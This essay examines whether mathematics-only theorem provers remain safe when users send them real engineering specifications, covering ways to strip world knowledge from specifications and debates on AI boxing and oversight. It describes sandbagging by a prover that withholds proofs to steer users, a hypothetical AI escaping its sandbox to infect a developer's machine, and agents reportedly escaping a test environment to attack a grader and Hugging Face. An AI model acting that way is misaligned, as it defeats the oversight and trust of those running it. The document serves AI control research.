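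A processor model contains enough bits to justify a long hypothesis, such as the existence of a physical world, many times over. But the bits support that hypothesis only to the extent that it predicts them. No theory of physics predicts that 000 means addition, so the operation codes would not be evidence for a physical world. The limited memory, the relaxed ordering of reads and writes, and the timers would count as evidence, since they make more sense if something physical does the calculating.

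Solomonoff induction would take infinite computing power, so nobody can run it, and Yudkowsky says he would bet against even a superintelligence coming close. A real prover would consider far fewer hypotheses and extract only the usable part of the information. It might also confidently reach wrong conclusions. The calculation is useful mainly for small files, because it sets an upper limit on what any reasoner with these starting weights could conclude from them.

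### Could a prover deduce the world from arithmetic?

The extreme case is a prover with no data. This case came up in a 2024 exchange on an AI safety forum. One participant claimed that an agent that thinks only about mathematical problems won't take over the world, because it need not even know that the world exists, and nobody can deduce its existence from first principles.

Another participant was unconvinced. He argued that people can't keep computers secure even against other people, and that an AI could break out of its software long before it knew anything about its users. It might then infect the machine of a developer who logged in to investigate the problem. He also thought that any worthwhile use of the system would require people to read and understand its proofs, which would let it send them much more information than a yes or no.

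A third person defended the idea, but only for a proof assistant slightly better than the best people, not for an arbitrarily powerful mind. He thought developers could keep the data clean enough for such a system. Somebody then asked why the system would need any data, since game-playing systems have learned from the rules alone, and whether anyone expected the AI to derive the existence of the physical world from the Peano axioms.

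These axioms define the whole numbers. They state, for example, that every number has a successor and that different numbers have different successors. The philosopher Neil Tennant (1998) considers almost the same question in reverse. In *Reply to Vorobey on Peano-Dedekind arithmetic*, a message to a mailing list, he asks what arithmetic a disembodied mind could devise in a universe with no physical objects. He answers that it would be exactly the arithmetic of these axioms, and maintains that logic alone forces it.

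If Tennant is right, the axioms would look the same in an empty universe as in ours. The likelihood ratio between the two would be 1, so no system, however intelligent, could learn from the axioms whether anything physical exists. The people who trust the axioms would be right on this narrow question. This doesn't affect the argument about security, because a system could still find a flaw in its software by trial and error.

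Stumbling is very different from planning, though, and everyone in the exchange was discussing a prover that sees only mathematics. The defender of the idea described mathematics plus programming as a harder case, in which developers would first have to remove the human traces from the code. A user who submits a processor model goes further than adding programming. The model describes a computer in 125,000 lines, so the prover no longer has to deduce from the whole numbers that computers exist.

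## Removing world knowledge from a specification

Much of what a processor's specification reveals plays no part in proving a theorem about the processor, so a user can remove some of it before sending the file. The result is a stripped specification, which has had names, constants or structure removed so that it reveals less about the world.

Programmers and engineers developed the main methods for other reasons, such as protecting commercial code or making large proofs manageable. The easiest method needs only a short script, while the most laborious can require people to do most of the proof themselves.

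### Changing the names

In the 2024 forum exchange about deducing the world from arithmetic, the defender of a narrow proof assistant wanted developers to "dehumanize" any code they trained it on by removing details, such as variable names, that could give clues about the physical universe. A user can also remove such details from a specification.

A script deletes the comments and replaces each identifier (a name the author chose, such as "train_position") with a meaningless one, using the same replacement throughout the file. The logic stays the same, so a proof of the renamed theorem becomes a proof of the original once the script puts the names back.

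*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) contains a suitable example. A verification condition is a formula that a tool derives from a program, and proving such formulas shows that the program meets its specification. One of them, slightly simplified, assumes

$$-\text{balancing} \;\le\; \text{hgt}(l) - \text{hgt}(r) \;\le\; \text{balancing}.$$

After renaming, the balance condition could be −k ≤ f(p) − f(q) ≤ k, with no mention of height or balance. But the file would still describe objects that are either empty or made of two smaller objects of the same kind, with f equal to 0 for the empty ones. Many programmers would recognise this as a balanced tree, a standard way of storing data so that a program can find it quickly.

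Names are also easy to miss. Another formula in the same work has variables called a and t, but the type of a is "Memory.addr", which reveals the subject to anyone who reads English. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) includes hand-picked examples in which meaningful names for theorems and assumptions help a language model translate a Lean statement back into the original problem. This is useful for the paper's purpose, but a cautious user wants to prevent it.

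A prover that has never seen English would learn little from the word "train". Renaming still helps because the prover could use shared names to connect tasks without knowing what the names mean, so the script should choose new random names for every task.

### Can a reader still tell what the file is about?

Most research on renaming tests language models on ordinary code, and researchers usually treat a drop in performance as a weakness. For a user who wants to keep the subject hidden, a drop is sometimes a success, because a model that can't tell what a program is *for* has learned less about the world. But if the model can't work out what the program *does*, it will also be worse at proving things about it.

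*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured both. In one example, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) recognised a program as the game Minesweeper. With the names removed, it described line by line how the program updated a grid, without identifying the game. The table gives some of the paper's wider results. Another run of GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100, and the figures for predicted outputs show the percentage that were correct on the first attempt.

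| Task | GPT-4o, original names | GPT-4o, renamed | DeepSeek V3, original names | DeepSeek V3, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a class (a unit of application code) | 87.3 | 58.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Summarise a solution to a programming-contest problem | 73.4 | 70.1 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Predict the output of a class | 76.6 | 70.2 | 90.0 | 85.5 |
| Predict the output of a contest solution | 82.9 | 75.5 | 99.3 | 98.6 |

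Renaming hid the purpose of application code fairly well but barely disguised contest solutions. Their variables usually already have names like a and n, so readers have to rely on the algorithm. For example, one short function takes the smaller of each pair of opposite letters in a word and writes it in both places. The models consistently described it as turning a word into a palindrome, whatever its variables were called. Formal specifications probably include both kinds of material. A cipher or a memory rule has a distinctive structure, while the rules of a benefits system might be harder to identify without their original names.

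In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recover the original names in code after three commercial or open-source tools had replaced them. Across 51 recent Java projects, the models recovered at best 16.42 per cent of names exactly, or 32.93 per cent for data fields. These figures understate how much meaning survives, because they count near misses as failures. In one example, a model guessed "getResource" for "getURL" and "logger" for "log", and a reader who gets that close has understood the code. However, the tools left standard library names unchanged, which gave the models clues that a more thorough script would remove.

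Renaming also gives no lasting protection, because a better reader can still use the structure that remains. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that renaming cut models' scores on one set of coding tasks from 76.49 to 40.20, and on another from 83.11 to 74.51. When the researchers adjusted which parts of the input the models concentrated on, scores on the same renamed files rose to 78.30 and 85.48, slightly higher than with the original names.

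A user could go further and choose *misleading* names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave programs names taken from unrelated programs and found that models often described the wrong program. Corrective prompts and extra training did not eliminate the effect, though it was smaller when models could find the answer nearby without the name. But false names would not affect a prover that knows no English, and they could easily confuse the people who have to check the file.

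### What renaming costs the prover

In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) scrambled the names of the definitions, axioms and theorems in the Natural Number Game, a series of Lean exercises that builds up arithmetic from Peano's axioms. There were six levels of scrambling, up to completely random strings. Five models tried to prove all 68 theorems, with five attempts at each level.

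All five models were significantly slower with scrambled names. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved significantly fewer theorems. The other three, which reason at length before answering (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2), had no significant loss of accuracy. However, the test was small, and GPT-5's result was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.086), so it may have lost a little accuracy. Partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than random ones, which is a reason to rename everything or nothing. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) suggests that random names can even help, by preventing a model that is looking for one sorting algorithm from being misled by a different method called "sort".

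Li points out that scrambled arithmetic still has the structure of arithmetic. No model tried to translate the names back or mentioned Peano, but a model can use a familiar pattern without mentioning it. A mathematics-only prover would presumably lose less than these models did, since it never relied on English words.

Methods that alter the formulas as well as the names can lower a prover's success rate more. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) restated 488 competition problems in 5 to 15 equivalent ways each, renaming the variables in only some of the versions. With eight attempts per problem, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4 per cent of one half of the set in its original form and 71.1 per cent when given a random restatement. On the other half, it solved 61.7 and 59.7 per cent. When the eight attempts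 were spread over eight restatements, it solved 77.2 per cent of the first half and 64.0 per cent of the second. If a prover fails on a stripped theorem, the user could therefore try several restatements before deciding that the theorem is too hard.

### Replacing numbers with variables

Renaming doesn't change the constants, which are often the most recognisable part of a specification. To remove them, the user asks for a more general theorem and substitutes the real values afterwards. The ACAS X theorem already has this form.

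The level crossing becomes a short lemma, a theorem whose main purpose is to help prove another one. Some letters from the earlier version have new meanings here:

- d is the distance from the sensor to the crossing, and v is the train's top speed.
- r is the longest the controller takes to react, and g is the longest the gate takes to close.
- c is the clearance, or how long before the train the gate has to be shut.
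- t₀, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the moments of the signal, the command, the gate's closing and the train's arrival.

The prover receives four assumptions,

$$t_1 \le t_0 + r, \qquad t_2 \le t_1 + g, \qquad t_3 \ge t_0 + \frac{d}{v}, \qquad \frac{d}{v} \ge r + g + c,$$

and has to prove that the gate is shut at least c before the train arrives:

$$t_2 \;\le\; t_0 + r + g \;\le\; t_0 + \frac{d}{v} - c \;\le\; t_3 - c.$$

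People then substitute the actual values, d = 1400, v = 40, r = 1, g = 12 and c = 20. The last assumption becomes

$$35 \ge 1 + 12 + 20,$$

which is true with 2 seconds to spare. The prover never sees these numbers, so it doesn't get the 50 bits or fewer that they could have conveyed. The same lemma also covers every other crossing of this design, so the railway doesn't need to submit a new task for each one.

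The specification still describes one process that goes through two delays in a row and another that takes at least d/v, and the first must finish before the second by some margin. The user can hide that something travels by replacing d/v with a single variable p, but then people have to work out themselves that p is 35 from the assumptions about speed, distance and direction (K1 to K3 in the original version). Those assumptions contain all the physics in the problem.

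Replacing constants with variables can also make a true theorem false. Suppose the user does want the prover to derive the travel time, and sends K1 to K3 with v in place of 40 and d in place of 1,400. The lemma now has a counterexample with v = −1 and d = −10, in which the train moves backwards. The constant 40 is obviously positive, but v > 0 has to be an explicit assumption. When generalising fails in this way, the prover can't find a proof, and the counterexample usually shows which condition is missing.

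The method works for many arbitrary details as well as for measurements. A user could replace the RISC-V operation codes with six variables and assume only that they are all different. But some theorems depend on a particular number. For example, 2²⁵⁵ − 19 is prime, but an arbitrary n might not be. Other theorems stay true but become much harder to prove. Software can often settle a question about 64-bit arithmetic by treating each number as 64 yes-or-no variables, but it can't do this when the width is unspecified.

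### Giving separate parts to separate provers

The methods described so far put the whole system in one file. A user can instead divide the system, give each part to a separate instance of the prover with no memory of the others, and combine the results using a technique called assume-guarantee reasoning.

Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the claim that part M guarantees G in any surroundings where A holds. If M₁ and M₂ run together, which the symbol ∥ represents, the simplest rule is

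$$\frac{\langle \text{true} \rangle\; M_1\; \langle A \rangle \qquad\quad \langle A \rangle\; M_2\; \langle R \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\; M_1 \parallel M_2\; \langle R \rangle}$$

The two claims above the line together justify the one below it. M₁ guarantees A unconditionally, because its assumption, "true", always holds. M₂ guarantees the requirement R if A holds. The whole system therefore guarantees R.

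In the level crossing example, one instance could receive the two delays and prove A, that the gate is shut within 13 seconds of the signal. Another could receive A and the facts about the train, and prove R. From A, the second instance could infer only that something finishes within 13 seconds, not that a controller operates a gate.

Here the user can hide even more, because the train doesn't react to the gate. The second instance could prove only that the train needs at least 35 seconds, and people could check that 13 + 20 ≤ 35. Neither instance would then receive the telltale 20-second margin.

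Most systems don't divide so neatly. Suppose the railway adds a signal that stops the train if the gate jams. A proof about the train now needs an assumption about when the signal turns red, which is information about the gate. The condition A at the boundary is an interface contract. Unless M₂ guarantees R by itself, A can't be empty, for the same reason that K can't. For the instance that works on M₂, the contract is the domain assumption, and the rest of the system is part of the world.

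Two contracts that depend on each other can both hold even when neither part works correctly. This happens if each contract requires its part to work correctly only as long as the other part does. Rules for such cases typically work forward in time, requiring each part to work correctly for one step longer than the other has so far. A proof checker should verify the rule as well as the separate proofs.

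Queyrut and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that smaller pieces reveal less. Their models were generally better at recovering the meaning of names when they saw a piece of code together with its surrounding class. But more context did not always help, and longer pieces of code were harder to interpret.

The main difficulty is finding good places to cut. The proof about M₂ fails if A is too weak, and the proof about M₁ fails if A is too strong. Parts that share memory are particularly hard to separate because the contract has to specify which part may change what, and when. The separation ends if developers later train a new version of the AI on all the pieces.

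### Dropping detail and putting some of it back

Abstraction replaces a detailed model with a coarser one that allows everything the original allows, and usually more. If nothing in the coarse model violates R, nothing in the detailed model does either. The user can therefore drop any detail that the proof does not need.

It is rarely obvious beforehand which details those are. In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues published a systematic way to find out, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

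1. Start with a very coarse model and try to prove R.
2. If this produces a counterexample, test it against the detailed model. It may reveal a real fault in the design.
3. If the detailed model rules it out, the counterexample is false. Find a fact that excludes it, add that fact to the coarse model and try again.

A tank has a rim at 100 centimetres and a sensor at 90. The water rises by at most 1 centimetre per second. When it reaches the sensor, a controller starts to close the inlet valve, which shuts within 6 seconds. The requirement is that the tank never overflows. The coarse model has only three possible events (the sensor comes on, the valve shuts, the tank overflows) and the rule that the valve shuts some time after the sensor comes on. It omits the water and all the numbers.

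| Round | Counterexample in the coarse model | Why the detailed model rules it out | Fact to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank overflows before the sensor comes on. | The water has to pass 90 cm on its way to 100 cm. | No overflow comes before the sensor signal. |
| 2 | The tank overflows while the valve is closing. | The water can rise only 6 cm in that time, to 96 cm. | No overflow comes between the signal and the closing of the valve. |
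| 3 | The tank overflows after the valve has shut. | Water can't enter through a shut valve, and there is no other inlet. | No overflow comes after the valve shuts. |

After the third round, the proof succeeds because an overflow would have to happen before, during or after the valve closes, and the specification now rules out all three. The prover still has no information about the height of the tank, the speed of the water or even whether there is any liquid. If the user deletes any one of the three restored facts, the corresponding counterexample returns, and no prover, however capable, can find a valid proof.

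The user could express these facts differently or merge them, but K must still contain the minimum that any proof of R requires. Abstraction can remove everything else, which in this case was nearly everything.

The usual software for this method uses both models, since it tests each counterexample against the detailed one. To keep the detailed model from the prover, people or a conventional tool have to run that test separately. The user should also avoid sending every round to the same instance, because the order of the requests also reveals information.

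Abstraction is safe only for requirements that must hold for everything the system might do. Some requirements are instead that something must be possible, such as a voter deceiving a coercer. An abstract model might allow a deception that no real voter could carry out, and a proof that relied on it would not show that real voters can deceive a coercer.

### A checklist before sending

A user could combine the methods as follows:

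1. Choose a proof whose difficulty is mathematical, and settle the easy facts about the world by hand.
2. Leave out every assumption that the proof can do without. A conventional tool can look for counterexamples after each deletion.
3. Replace constants with variables, and add any conditions that the numbers satisfied without anyone mentioning them.
4. Divide the task where the contract between the parts is short, and use a fresh instance for each part.
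5. Delete the comments and rename everything, including types, theorems and files, with new names for each task.
6. Show the result to a strong general model that has no contact with the prover, and ask what it describes. Count near misses as failures, and repeat the test when better models appear.
7. Confirm in the proof checker that the stripped theorem, with the real values, gives the original requirement.

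### The work that moves to people

A mistake in substituting the values can undo the whole proof, even though this looks like the easiest step. Suppose the gate takes 20 seconds to close, but someone enters this in minutes, as 0.33. The check becomes 35 ≥ 1 + 0.33 + 20, so the design passes, but the gate actually shuts only 14 seconds before the train arrives, instead of the required 20. Anyone who has seen a level crossing would doubt that a gate could close in a third of a second. The prover can't detect the mistake because it isn't given the number, and it has no information about gates to check the number against.

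Checking that the stripped theorem still implies the original is easier to automate. Olejniczak and colleagues gave each of their restatements a Lean certificate, which is a formal proof that converts any proof of the new version into a proof of the old one. It must show that the original assumptions imply each of the new ones and that the new conclusion implies the original. Their certificates also prove the reverse direction because they wanted equivalent problems. A user who strips a specification only needs to prove that the new theorem implies the original, since the new theorem can be stronger than the requirement.

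The certificate for the level crossing is a few lines of arithmetic, but for a large system it could be a substantial proof. The mathematics-only prover can't help write it, because the certificate contains the original specification, including all the facts that the user removed. People have to write it themselves, or use conventional software or an AI system that already knows about the world.

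Choosing the lemmas is probably the hardest work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that an early version of Claude Code, a general AI agent for programming, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a human "project manager". Newer systems may need less guidance, but they can understand what a proof is for. An ignorant prover can't, so the person working with it has to do all the planning, and each lemma they choose still gives the prover a little information about what people want.

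Stripping can be more useful than the small examples here suggest. Removing the world knowledge from the crossing and the tank left almost nothing to prove. The ACAS X theorem, by contrast, was hard to prove mostly because of its geometry, and a prover could do much of that work without learning how quickly pilots react. It could save people far less work on a proof that is hard because of thousands of separate facts about a real machine, since most of those facts would have to stay in the specification.

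## Does the safety argument survive?

Stripping a specification removes some world knowledge, but a proof about a real machine still needs a lot of it. Whether a prover that receives this knowledge is still safe depends on why it was kept ignorant. Its ignorance was meant to prevent manipulation and plans outside the task, keep audits independent, and make failures milder.

| Job | Knowledge that would defeat it | Specifications that supply it | Other protection | Does the job survive? |
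|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent manipulation | How the users read proofs and react to success or failure | Models of voters, drivers and pilots supply general facts. A long series of requests from one user supplies particular ones. | Narrow outputs, and a fresh copy of the prover for each task | Mostly. A reaction time or a tax threshold doesn't show what would persuade an engineer. |
| Prevent plans outside the task | That computers exist, that the prover runs on one, and that its outputs reach something | Models of processors, operating systems and networks | A sealed computer with no tools or network | Not for these specifications. The facts are so general that one file may be enough. |
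| Keep audits independent | Flaws in the checker and blind spots of the reviewers | A description of the checker, or of the software and hardware underneath it | Several independent kernels, and people who write the theorem themselves | Yes, unless the task is to verify the checker. |
| Make failures milder | What people value and fear | Rules for medical triage, family benefits or acceptable risk | The prover's objective is to find proofs, not to bring about what they describe. | Yes for hardware, less so for human requirements. |

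The last row needs some explanation. If someone flips a sign in the training of a prover that works on triage, the prover learns to avoid proving theorems about patients, which is useless but doesn't hurt patients. The danger is greater if the AI also designs the triage program. With a flipped sign in R, it could produce a harmful program and a valid proof that the program satisfies the altered R.

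### An oracle that is safe and useless

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which Alice proposes safer and safer designs for an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds a flaw in each. Alice seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that the currents in its transistors give off radio waves too. She puts it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about people, but he thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She limits it to answers of a few bits. He objects that it can still choose when to answer, and that even one bit of advice could favour a future AI it expects to cooperate with.

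Bob relents only when the machine's entire job is to prove, from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. This design is called the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Bob agrees that it might work but complains that it is useless. It could tell people whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, but he can't see how that would save the world. In his own field, the theory of safe AI, most of the work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice suggests that the machine could also propose theorems, he answers that this would give it a rich channel for influencing how people design future AI.

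Whether Bob's complaint holds depends on what he wants the oracle for. An engineer with a finished chip design has an exact theorem in advance, and a one-bit answer confirming the design could be very valuable. But that theorem contains a description of the chip, so the prover is no longer ignorant of the world, and safety has to come from the prover's narrow output.

The output is narrow. If a theorem is false and the checker is sound, the verdict is 0 whatever the prover does. If the theorem has a proof that the prover can find, the prover can produce it or hold it back. Each verdict therefore conveys at most one bit, and a thousand verdicts convey at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. Timing can raise this limit. If users see in which of 1,024 minutes a proof arrived, one verdict can convey about 10 bits. Releasing every verdict at a fixed time would prevent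 this. A published proof of a million lines could convey millions of bits.

Withholding a proof is the subtler problem, because nobody can detect it from the verdict. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves that any proof-search program with a rule for when to give up must fail on infinitely many provable theorems, however well it chooses what to try. A deliberate failure therefore looks the same as a genuine one. A prover could use such failures to steer users towards a different design without ever submitting a false proof, but only if it knew that they abandon a design after a failed verification and had some reason to prefer the other one. Users can also check a failure by trying the theorem on an unrelated prover.

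### Shah's argument from bits

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Kumar and Garrabrant with a more general argument about usefulness. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of possible behaviors that remain.

If a city could build about a million (2²⁰) different transit systems, singling out the best one would take 20 bits. A formal requirement that about a thousand designs satisfy supplies roughly 10 of those bits, and people have to supply the other 10 by comparing the remaining designs. Shah argues that the most useful AI systems will be those that obtain the most bits of this kind and interpret them correctly. A system with that many bits understands people very well, so all the problems with human models return. Withholding the bits avoids those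 problems but limits what the system can do. He compares Siri, the phone assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

Shah says tools with formal specifications may be an exception, although he expects a limit there too. A prover fits the exception well because any valid proof of the theorem counts as success, so it doesn't have to infer what its users meant.

A proof of R guarantees little about what people need unless somebody has put a lot of information about those needs into R, and the prover then receives that information in its file. Users can avoid this only by withholding some of the information, as they do when they send a stripped lemma and check the rest by hand. How much they can withhold depends on how much of the problem they can solve without the prover.

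Shah's other objection is about competition. He thinks people could probably build AI without human models, but it would perform worse, and rivals who kept human models would have more useful systems. An ignorant system would then make a difference only if the whole world coordinated, or if one group was far enough ahead to accept the lower performance. Events since then mostly support him. General models lead in mathematics, and ARIA stopped investing in specialised AI for proofs because general systems had improved so fast.

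### Hiding facts from a system that keeps improving

Christiano has a different worry, which he calls security through obscurity. He distrusts any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated AI system. He has this concern about avoiding human models in general.

He draws an analogy with cryptography, where hiding a key is very different from hiding how the protocol works. A good key is a random number, so knowing half of its digits doesn't help anyone guess the others, and if it leaks, the owner can choose a new one. It's also easy to calculate how many guesses an attacker would need. If the attacker becomes a thousand times faster, a 128-bit key is still as hard to guess as a key of about 118 bits was before.

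Facts about the world have none of these advantages. They are connected, so a reader who learns that memory is limited and that signals take time can guess that something physical does the calculating. People can't change their psychology after facts about it leak. Nobody can calculate how much harder the guessing gets when a specification omits a particular fact, because that depends on what the next version of the system can infer from the remaining facts.

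Christiano concedes that moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him uncomfortable. He prefers methods that work even if the AI has a good model of people and of its own training, and would reconsider hiding information only if those methods failed. His concern applies more strongly to a prover with real engineering tasks than to the systems he had in mind, because he feared that the environment would leak information by accident, whereas a user who sends a specification discloses information deliberately.

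### A line that overseers can see

Garrabrant defended the search for AI without human models in a 2021 conversation with Shah. By then, his main reason differed from those he and Kumar gave in 2019. He had become more interested in what people can detect when they inspect an AI's internal reasoning.

Garrabrant thinks that with a lot of work, people might learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He has no hope that they could distinguish an AI that models humans to help them from one that models humans to manipulate them. A rule against thinking about humans at all would therefore be much easier to enforce, even though it also forbids many harmless thoughts.

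On this view, ignorance has a use that isn't among the four jobs. It lets inspectors treat signs of knowledge about the world as a warning. If they find something that resembles a model of a person in a prover that is supposed to be working on number theory, they can stop the prover at once, without working out what the model is for.

A specification can make this alarm useless. A prover given the ACAS X figures for pilots ought to represent something that takes 5 seconds to respond, because the proof depends on it. Inspectors would learn nothing about the prover's intentions from finding that representation. A processor specification makes thinking about computers part of the prover's job, though thoughts about people would still raise the alarm.

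Someone in the audience asked whether reasoning about agents in general should be allowed. A system might attack whoever was running its sandbox if it understood that they were some kind of agent, even if it didn't know they were human. Garrabrant answered that such reasoning is already scary, though less so than reasoning about people, and Shah would also forbid it. Many security specifications fail this stricter test, because the saboteur who intercepts messages is an agent with aims of his own, and a prover can't analyse the protocol without working out what he could do.

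The conversation also changed Shah's mind on a point that favours provers. He had thought that how much an AI learns about people depends almost entirely on its task, but Garrabrant persuaded him that the type of feedback matters too. If people judge how the AI reached its answer, and not only the answer, their judgements contain a lot of information about how people think. Shah guessed that this might increase the amount of human information tenfold for a physics task (a figure he said he made up), but by only about 1 per cent for sales and marketing, which already involves a lot of it. A proof checker gives feedback only on results and uses no human judgement, so training a prover with one reveals far less about people than training it to please its supervisors.

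Garrabrant admitted that this has a drawback. An AI that doesn't learn to reason from people has to discover how through something like evolution, and may end up reasoning in an alien way. Inspectors could then find it hard to recognise its thoughts about humans, if it had any.

Neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected the AI's ignorance to last. Shah thought an AI confined to science would be the less risky option while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but the much scarier one if it was far smarter. An AI with goals might want more resources and so have a reason to learn about the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and carry out a treacherous turn, which means behaving well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever.

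Garrabrant and Shah disagreed more about whether a mathematics-only AI was worth pursuing. Garrabrant struggled to describe what it would be for. His example, which he called silly, was to have it invent the technology to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, on which people could run a safer kind of AI. Shah thought the usual approach, in which people guide the AI's reasoning, was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every approach, including his own, and wanted researchers to keep looking at several.

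### What the prover would still lack

A specification gives a prover knowledge, but a harmful plan also requires a motive and some way to act. Invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that training has left the prover with goals beyond its task, and a 1 in 10 chance that its outputs are rich enough to carry out a plan. Suppose also that it has a 1 in 100 chance of knowing enough about the world if it works only on pure mathematics, but a 1 in 2 chance after it reads a processor specification. If these are independent, the risks are

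$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.005.$$

The specification makes the danger 50 times as great, but it is still only 1 in 200. Some people think the rationale has failed because the danger rose so much, while others think the system is still fairly safe because the danger remains low.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the two probabilities are independent. A more capable prover is better both at inferring facts about the world and at finding unexpected uses for its outputs, so the probabilities rise together. Multiplying them seems reasonable for a system only slightly better than the best human mathematicians, but it isn't for an arbitrarily powerful one.

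The claim about motives also needs qualifying. A prover that reads a definition of coercion-resistance doesn't start wanting to coerce voters, because the formulas are material to work on, not a reward. But a prover that already wanted to prove more theorems could pursue that goal outside the task once it knew about computers. In a related point about human models, Shah doubts that thinking about people could ever be completely useless to an AI, since it can probably learn something helpful from the fact that humans decided to build it.

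The gaps in a prover's knowledge protect people better than they protect computers. To manipulate an engineer, a prover would have to know that engineers read its proofs, which features of a proof affect them, and what they would do next. A thousand facts about braking distances include none of this. The filtering experiments fit this view, since the models used the facts they were given but never had to supply missing ones. To exploit a flaw in a program, however, a prover may need only the program itself, which a full specification includes.

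If each task goes to a fresh copy of the AI, that copy has only one specification to learn from and one chance to act. Bob's worry about AI systems cooperating applies here in principle, since identical copies could all follow the same plan without communicating. But each copy would first have to work out that the others exist and which specifications they will receive, and a single specification doesn't contain that information.

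People can also withhold the missing information by sending the prover only lemmas. In the level-crossing example, the prover worked with an inequality, and only the people knew it was about trains. This protection takes the most work, but it is the most reliable, because the prover can't infer a fact from a file that fits equally well whether the fact is true or false.

### Trusting the proof whatever the prover knows

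In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro take the opposite approach and assume that the AI knows everything and may be hostile. Language models could already write code, plan attacks, and deceive and manipulate people in 2023, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect later systems to surpass the best humans at all of these. Their safety argument doesn't depend on the AI being ignorant, because even the most intelligent system can't prove a false statement.

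They would therefore let AI write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would remain in charge of the specification, with AI helping them make sure it includes everything they want. The hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof.

This means people can know that a proof is correct without keeping the AI ignorant of the world. But a correct proof makes a real system safe only under certain conditions. Kang and Kim list four: the checker accepts only genuine proofs, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the formal model matches the deployed system.

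The checker is the easiest of these to test, and people have kept finding faults. After the two bugs of July 2026, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more that AI testing had exposed. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to produce two proofs of a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short proof of the theorem that passes Lean's checker by exploiting a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. By comparison, Anthropic's announced formalization of the theorem takes 13 million lines. Lean runs a public arena where anyone can submit an independent kernel for cross-checking.

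An inconsistent theory would prove everything, including that every program is safe. No consistent theory as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency, so users have to take the consistency of Lean's theory on trust, as mathematicians do. Consistency is all they need to trust a theorem that a program never does some bad thing. If such a theorem were false, the bad thing would happen in some particular run. The theory could confirm that run step by step, so it would prove both the theorem and its negation, which a consistent theory can't do.

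Wrong definitions are harder to catch, because every proof based on them still passes. Cryspen, which makes a verified encryption library called libcrux, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) claims to have found three, two in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard and one in a correctness proof that the documentation describes as complete. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, so its account may not be neutral, but the two specification errors it describes are of a kind that a proof checker can't detect.

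The fourth condition failed for lean-zip, a file compression program that its developers wrote and verified in Lean. Someone used Claude to test it, and jmason.ie (2026) quotes the finding that, in 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors of the kinds that usually cause security holes. But the tests found two bugs outside the proofs. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* explains that one was in the code that opens archive files, which nobody had proved any theorems about. It read a size from an untrusted file and tried to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on and that every Lean proof assumes is correct. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* recommends writing software directly in a proof assistant's own language, so there is no separate model to get wrong.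 The developers of lean-zip did this, but their proofs still didn't cover the runtime.

Because of these gaps, keeping the AI ignorant of the world is useful even when people check every proof. An AI that writes a program along with its proof can choose among all the programs that satisfy R. Some of them may be harmful in ways that R doesn't cover, such as leaking a secret through their running time. A hostile AI that knew about timing could choose one of those on purpose and supply a valid proof, while an AI that didn't know about it could choose one only by accident.

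Checking a proof also has no effect on what the prover does before submitting it. Kang and Kim describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment through the service it used to download software packages. About 700 of them attacked the program that graded their work, and then Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking their final answers would not have stopped any of this. The agents had tools and some access to a network, and they knew what both were for. A prover that can only write candidate proofs, and has never heard of a network, would have had much less of the access and knowledge these attacks required.

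### Pure mathematics

The ignorance rationale holds almost completely for pure mathematics. K is empty, and a prover trained on axioms and its own conjectures would find it very hard to form a plan from the weak clues in people's choice of problems. Garrabrant's alarm also works, because a prover has no reason to think about people or computers when proving a theorem in number theory.

The user can probably read the proofs safely instead of receiving only a one-bit verdict, at least if the prover has roughly human ability. A sealed computer and several kernels are still sensible, since trial and error can reveal flaws in software.

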